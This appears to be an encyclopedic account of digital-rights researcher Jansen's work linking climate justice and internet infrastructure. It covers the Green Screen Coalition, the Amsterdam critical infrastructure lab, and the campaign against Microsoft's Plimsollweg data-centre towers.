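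Jansen, Gülmez and colleagues (2023) reported on the discussion in *The Climate Crisis Is a Digital Rights Crisis*, which they presented at Computing within Limits, a yearly workshop on computing and ecological limits. The paper starts from the contradiction that governments and companies promote digital technology as a way to avoid climate breakdown, while the same technology spreads disinformation and helps to surveil climate activists. It also describes a digital divide in which some communities supply the land and labour for the internet but remain poorly connected to it.

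The participants, who came from civil society and policymaking, talked mostly about the material side of digital infrastructure. They were also aware that governance and companies' business models affect whether infrastructure is fair, and the authors wanted future legislation to cover both. This is a useful record of what people at one European digital rights event had in mind, but it cannot show whether they accepted the framing, because the organisers had put it in the session's title. The moderator, the note-taker and both speakers were among Jansen's co-authors, as was Becky Kazansky, who had led The Engine Room's research. Much of the case for linking the two causes therefore came from a small group of people who already believed in it.

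There is better evidence that climate activists need some of what digital rights groups can provide. An article on Apolitical, a platform for public servants, reported that people working with climate movements saw an enormous need for more digital security support, as new laws banned protests and surveillance increased. Jansen had organised similar help at Hivos. The Engine Room's *How can the digital rights community support Climate Justice?* reports that participants in community calls also asked digital rights groups to address mineral mining, hold social media companies accountable for climate disinformation, and support privacy tools and the right to repair devices.

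These requests call for cooperation, which doesn't require groups to agree that one crisis is the other. The stronger claim is mainly useful for persuading digital rights organisations and their funders that the climate falls within their remit. It also makes conflicts between the causes easier to miss. Simons (2020) represented an environmental organisation at a digital rights strategy meeting and afterwards wrote in *When Climate Justice and Digital Rights Collide* that efforts to fight climate change can harm digital rights. For instance, a smart electricity meter may help a household save energy but also record when people are at home.

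The idea still reached the organisations Jansen had in mind. EDRi's *Locating climate justice in digital rights work at the EU level* (2024) announced a study the network had commissioned on how to bring the two subjects together.

### The Green Screen Coalition

The funders' group became the Green Screen Coalition, which Jansen and Richman led together. Its members say they began working together in 2020, before the MozFest session. They include Mozilla, Ford, Ariadne, the Internet Society Foundation, the German foundation Stiftung Mercator and the Green Web Foundation.

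In October 2022 the Green Screen Coalition brought about fifty people to Berlin, including Indigenous organisers, environmental campaigners and funders. Jansen, Richman and Katrin Fritsch wrote the coalition's report on the meeting. One group discussed the bodies that set internet standards and found them exclusive, hard for newcomers to navigate and centred on the Global North. Its members wondered whether trying to influence these bodies was worth the effort and decided that it was. They suggested, for example, that the Internet Engineering Task Force should consider environmental effects in its documents, as it had learned to do with privacy.

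The coalition held its next large meeting in Costa Rica in 2023. After feedback from Berlin, the organisers had added sessions on large extractive projects, misleading climate solutions and fair infrastructure. Participants then got them to include climate migration, solidarity with Indigenous people and the power of funders.

In *Embracing imperfect methodologies for cross-territorial collaboration*, Richman and Jansen wrote that they had used the word "extractivism" so often that it had lost its force, and that Indigenous activists had made them reconsider it. To the activists, mining other people's territory was simply stealing. The two also criticised non-governmental organisations for claiming issues much as mining companies claim land, and admitted that their own actions sometimes contradicted their commitments. Their essay appeared in a special edition of *Branch*, an online magazine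 about a sustainable internet. They edited that edition with Fritsch and Katherine Waters, and it carried articles in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

The temporary small-grants scheme promised in the Berlin report became the Catalyst Fund, which supports people working on climate justice and digital rights together. In June 2024, when the coalition had chosen its first recipients, Lisa Gutermuth of the Mozilla Foundation called the fund one of the first explicit attempts to invest in such work.

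In the same announcement, Gutermuth described a separate Mozilla programme that had given $500,000 to ten projects using open-source AI for tasks such as tracking methane emissions and exposing harmful mining. Richman and Jansen had argued that people in the Global North should work towards societies based on limits and on reducing and redistributing digital infrastructure. The coalition's members could differ over how much technology would help, even if they agreed that digital rights work should address the climate.

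Jansen also continued to work with Thorne. They later edited a section of *Branch* on regenerative approaches to digital infrastructure, and in 2024 they published an essay on the idea of "sustainable AI".

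## Co-founding the critical infrastructure lab in Amsterdam

Jansen, Niels ten Oever and Maxigas founded the critical infrastructure lab at the University of Amsterdam in 2023. Jansen brought her work on the environment and her contacts among campaigners and funders. Ten Oever, an assistant professor in European Studies, had read her thesis in draft. According to his profile from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, he studies how norms, values and ideologies become part of communication networks and how people resist them. Maxigas, who usually publishes under that one name, described Dutch infrastructure at the lab's launch as a legacy of the Dutch East India Company, in whose former headquarters part of the event was held.

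The first funders were the Ford Foundation, the Internet Society Foundation and Omidyar Network, according to an attendee's report for the Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation for responsible innovation. Ford gave core support, and its programme officer told the audience that it wanted to know how infrastructure matters for reducing inequality. The Internet Society Foundation's *The critical infrastructure lab* lists a $250,000 grant that ended in December 2024. Ford and the Internet Society Foundation also belong to the Green Screen Coalition, so some of the lab's money came from the kind of funder Jansen had been trying to interest in the climate.

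In July 2026 Jansen's Tech Policy Press profile still listed her as a postdoctoral researcher in media studies and a co-principal investigator at the lab, sharing responsibility for leading its research. Fossielvrij's *Webinar*, an environmental group's announcement of an online talk she gave on 19 October 2026, places her at the lab without giving her title.

### Geopolitics, standards and environment

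The founders wanted to know how internet infrastructure changes who holds power and who depends on whose resources, and how it could serve the public better. They divided the work into three areas.

The environmental research starts inside a data centre. Researchers survey the equipment, ask operators to check the results, and trace the raw materials back to the places that produce them. They then study the harm through interviews, focus groups and workshops, including with local groups in the affected places. This plan addresses a weakness of Jansen's thesis, for which she did not interview the people the police had scored.

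In its work on geopolitics, the lab studies how governments and international organisations reshape communication networks. At the launch, Ksenia Ermoshina described how Russia had turned a decentralised, well-connected internet into one it could censor, then rerouted the networks of occupied Crimea through Russian providers.

Standards are the technical rules that allow equipment and software from different makers to work together, as in 5G mobile networks. The lab's researchers read source code, build prototypes and watch engineers at work. At the launch, Corinne Cath, who had written about algorithm registers with Jansen, presented her study of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. She had found that it was formally open, but that informal networks and abrasive manners kept people out. Participants who denied that technical discussions were political also strengthened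 the companies taking part. People at the Green Screen Coalition's Berlin meeting had made similar complaints.

Ten Oever pointed out that the lab's name has a double meaning, because infrastructure is critical to people and scholars should also be critical of it. The Linz festival AMRO, where Jansen had taught privacy workshops, gives the lab's aim in its profile *critical infrastructure lab* as "alternative infrastructural futures that centre people and planet over capital and control".

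### Electricity from mud

Ten Oever showed the University of Amsterdam's interviewer three jars of mud containing geobacter, a bacterium that releases electrons as it breaks down organic material. The researchers used these electrons to generate electricity.

Now that the researchers had a small electricity system of their own, they began to ask how they could adapt the whole system to run on the bacteria alone, whereas someone who plugs in a device normally thinks about how much energy it needs. Ten Oever said this approach felt awkward at first but that they found "an enormous amount of freedom" in it.

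The jars are useful because they make a limit visible, which a wall socket does not. They cannot show whether a bank or a hospital could manage with less computing. They also leave out the hardest part of living with a limit, which is competing with others for the electricity.

### Three towers on Plimsollweg

There was plenty of competition for grid capacity in Amsterdam. A shortage threatened the city's plans for 30,000 homes and 50 schools, according to DutchNews.nl's *Massive Amsterdam Microsoft data centre gets green light* (2026). Meanwhile, the British developer Pure DC had permits for three data-centre towers, each 85 metres high, on Plimsollweg in the western port area, and Microsoft was to rent all three.

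On 10 December 2025 the Dutch legal foundation PILP sent a letter about the towers to the city and the province of Noord-Holland on behalf of the lab, Leitmotiv, Advocates for the Future, Bits of Freedom and DeGoedeZaak. w.media's *Microsoft’s upcoming data center in Amsterdam raises power and land use concerns* (2026) also includes the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 in the group. A minister later summarised their case in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), the Dutch lower house's record of written questions and answers. The organisations objected that the towers would take up grid capacity that housing and other businesses needed, even though the country restricted very large data centres and the city had its own moratorium. They argued that a well-functioning democracy should be able to reconsider earlier decisions.

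The coalition also took legal advice on whether the authorities had granted the permits lawfully, and shared the findings with members of the city council and the provincial executive.

Jansen said that the towers "could potentially consume as much electricity as all Amsterdam households combined". The figures support this if the towers draw full power day and night. The minister gave the grid connection as 33 megawatts per tower, or 99 in total, which comes to about 870 million kilowatt-hours a year at full power. Amsterdam's households use 869 million, according to Darroch (2026), in *Campaigners call for Amsterdam to pull plug on giant data centre*. But data centres do not necessarily use their whole connection. News reports put the campus at 78 megawatts, and at that level it would use a little under four-fifths as much as the households. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Activists occupy site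 of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam*, repeated a newspaper's comparison with "the whole of Amsterdam", which is a larger claim than Jansen's because a city's offices, factories and trams use electricity too.

#### Why the bans did not apply

Since 2022 the Dutch government has restricted "hyperscale" data centres, which it defines as those with more than ten hectares of built floor area and a connection of at least 70 megawatts. Critics said Pure DC had got round the rule by presenting one large data centre as three small ones. The province had encouraged this criticism by telling a councillor that "these three separate data centres" did not meet the criteria.

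The minister said that the division made no difference. Together the towers cover 2.2 hectares, so they would fall outside the ban even as a single project, and would still do so if Pure DC applied today. A developer can therefore avoid the ban by building upwards, however much electricity the data centre uses. In January 2026, during the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur* (oral questions), a member of parliament proposed that meeting either criterion should be enough for the ban to apply. The minister at the time, Mona Keijzer, said that this was worth considering but no longer up to her.

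The permits are harder to reconcile with the city's rules. DutchNews.nl reported that Amsterdam's ban did not apply to the towers because the plans dated from 2016. But the council froze data-centre development for a year in July 2019, and the building permit application came that December. The minister listed both dates but did not explain why the freeze had not stopped the application.

The coalition's letter also came late, twelve weeks after the period for appeals against the second tower's environmental permit ended on 17 September 2025. The city had issued the building permit in November 2020, and the province had granted the environmental permits on 15 July 2025. Nobody had objected to the draft permit for the second tower, according to *Vergunning verleend* (2025), a notice from the regional environment agency, Omgevingsdienst Noordzeekanaalgebied.

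#### What came of the letter

The letter did not stop the towers. In April 2026 the minister wrote that she knew of no way to change or revoke the permit unless new environmental law applied. The developer had also secured its grid capacity before the shortage, and the authorities could not reassign it. An appeal against the environmental permits was still pending.

It did get politicians to discuss the project. Two members of the Party for the Animals put 27 questions to the government, several of them based on the letter. The minister declined to meet the organisations but said that the city and province would meet them. She also said that, as parliament had requested, the cabinet would examine whether it needed further policy for future cases. *What a Dutch Lawsuit Reveals About Challenging Data Center Secrecy in Europe* (van Veen, Maslyka and Cath, 2026), written by members of two of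 the organisations, reports that journalists working with the coalition discovered that Microsoft would be the only tenant.

The towers were under construction by November 2026. eNCA reported in *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026) that several hundred activists climbed the fences on 6 November and stopped work for the day. Police arrested between 150 and 200 of them. Some of the protesters objected to Microsoft's business with the Israeli military, a different grievance from the one in the letter.

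Two other disputes near Amsterdam are easily confused with this one. The American company Equinix plans a data centre in the Zuidoost district, and the draft permit allowed it 1.1 billion litres of drinking water a year. Residents there acted earlier in the process, sending more than four hundred objections to the draft, according to The Firewall's *Datahonger van Big Tech leidt ook in Nederland tot meer datacenters* (2026). In Haarlem, the Australian developer Goodman sued the national grid operator, TenneT, for refusing it a connection and lost. Goodman appealed, and Leitmotiv and ARTICLE 19 asked to intervene on TenneT's side.

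### From growth to scarcity

Jansen's publications since 2023, listed by the University of Amsterdam, place the towers in a larger argument. The title of her 2023 essay for Cath's collection *Eaten by the Internet* states her position: "The problem is growth". In this view, cleaner data centres will not be enough if companies keep building more of them.

Dutch figures may explain her view. The electricity use of the country's data centres tripled between 2017 and 2024, and the industry's own association expects it to double again by 2031. The technology expert Danny Mekic described one mechanism in EenVandaag's *Protest tegen 'stroomslurpend' Microsoft-datacenter, maar kunnen we zonder?* (2026), a Dutch current affairs report. He said that as companies build more data centres, computing becomes cheaper and people use more of it.

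In 2024 Jansen and Michelle Thorne published "Predatory Delay and Other Myths of 'Sustainable AI'" in a collection on European industrial policy from the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. The futurist Alex Steffen coined "predatory delay" for slowing down necessary change to keep profiting from a harmful system. Accusing a company of predatory delay suggests that its promise of greener technology may be part of the harm. The same year, Jansen and Cath ran a workshop at Privacy Camp and published the report as *Down with Data Centres* (2024). Jansen's session at the previous year's conference had still been about whether the climate crisis was a digital rights issue.

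A 2025 essay, "From growth to scarcity", examined whether internet governance can meet the ecological crisis. Jansen and ten Oever then wrote "More Compute for a Burning Planet? A Scarcity Approach to AI Infrastructures" (2026). "Compute" is the industry's word for processing power. Companies usually forecast how much compute customers will want, then look for enough electricity, water, land and chips. A scarcity approach means starting with the available resources and working out what computing they can support, as the researchers did with their jars of mud.

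The Dutch electricity grid already works partly in this way. Since April 2024, where the grid is full, the energy regulator's rules have given priority for new capacity to uses such as housing. A commercial data centre gets no priority unless a vital service such as a hospital needs it. The Plimsollweg towers were exempt only because their developer had reserved capacity earlier. The rules do not cap total capacity, so a data centre can still connect once the operator has expanded the grid. They set the order in which users connect, whereas Jansen and ten Oever reject the assumption that the infrastructure should keep growing.

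One difficulty with their position is that a limit in Amsterdam may send a data centre to another city or country, so it would have to apply widely to reduce the total. Another is that somebody must decide which computing matters most. The Dutch data-centre association points out that payments, health care, education and working from home all depend on its members. That is a good reason to have data centres, but it does not show how many the country needs or whether a new one for AI should come before homes. Mekic would settle this by charging large users more for electricity. Higher prices would reduce demand, but they would also favour companies as rich as Microsoft, which fits poorly with the lab's aim of putting people before capital.

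The chapter is in *AI Infrastructures and Sustainability* (2026), which Jansen edited with Anne Mollen, Sigrid Kannengießer and Julia Velkova. The editors subtitled their introduction "De-Centring Artificial Intelligence and Rethinking Sustainability".

### The European plan to triple capacity

The European Commission is moving in the opposite direction. The University of Amsterdam reported that the Commission aims to triple the number of data centres within five years, while The Firewall described the goal as tripling their capacity. Capacity matters more for the environment, since one new data centre may use as much electricity as dozens of old ones.

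The Commission argues that Europe must expand to compete with the United States and China and to protect its digital sovereignty, or control over the digital systems it depends on. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market for cloud computing, in which customers rent processing power and storage over the internet. According to CADE's *ARTICLE 19 urges EU to rethink its Cloud and AI Development Act*, the Commission intends its planned law to strengthen Europe's own cloud and AI infrastructure. The Dutch government similarly calls investment in data centres essential for competitiveness and autonomy. It rejects the description of them as a waste of scarce energy, but accepts that the industry wants more space and power than the country can provide.

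Asked what Europe would gain by winning the race, Ten Oever answered "a ruined planet", and said that digital systems depend on energy, labour and physical resources that are "anything but boundless". He would rather see Europe invest in open software and hardware, which others can inspect and adapt, and have governments, universities, civil society and companies work together on them.

That reply will not persuade someone who thinks dependence on American companies is the more urgent danger. Cath's objection is more useful against this view. In *EU*, ARTICLE 19's statement on the planned law, she warned that without strong human rights foundations, extra capacity would simply give the current market leaders more facilities.

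The Plimsollweg towers, for example, will add a great deal of capacity in Europe, all of it for Microsoft. The Dutch minister said this did not affect the country's dependence, which customers determine by choosing a provider. If she is right, building more data centres will not by itself reduce that dependence either. Rick Pijpers, who represents Dutch data-centre companies, complained that "everything is going to the Americans" and that local firms could hardly get grid capacity. He shares the lab's concern about who gets the electricity but not its objection to growth, because he wants Dutch companies to have room to grow.

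Jansen has also studied why sovereignty has become so attractive. With ten Oever, Maxigas and S. Vorndran, she published "Infrastructural anxiety and digital sovereignty" (2026), on the perceived loss of control in Dutch communication networks, in the internet research journal *First Monday*. In March 2026 the lab was working on a study of the technical impact of digital sovereignty for the Commission. Ten Oever took such requests as a sign that the lab's work was having an effect. The requests show that policymakers want the lab's expertise, but in November the European Union was still aiming to triple its capacity.
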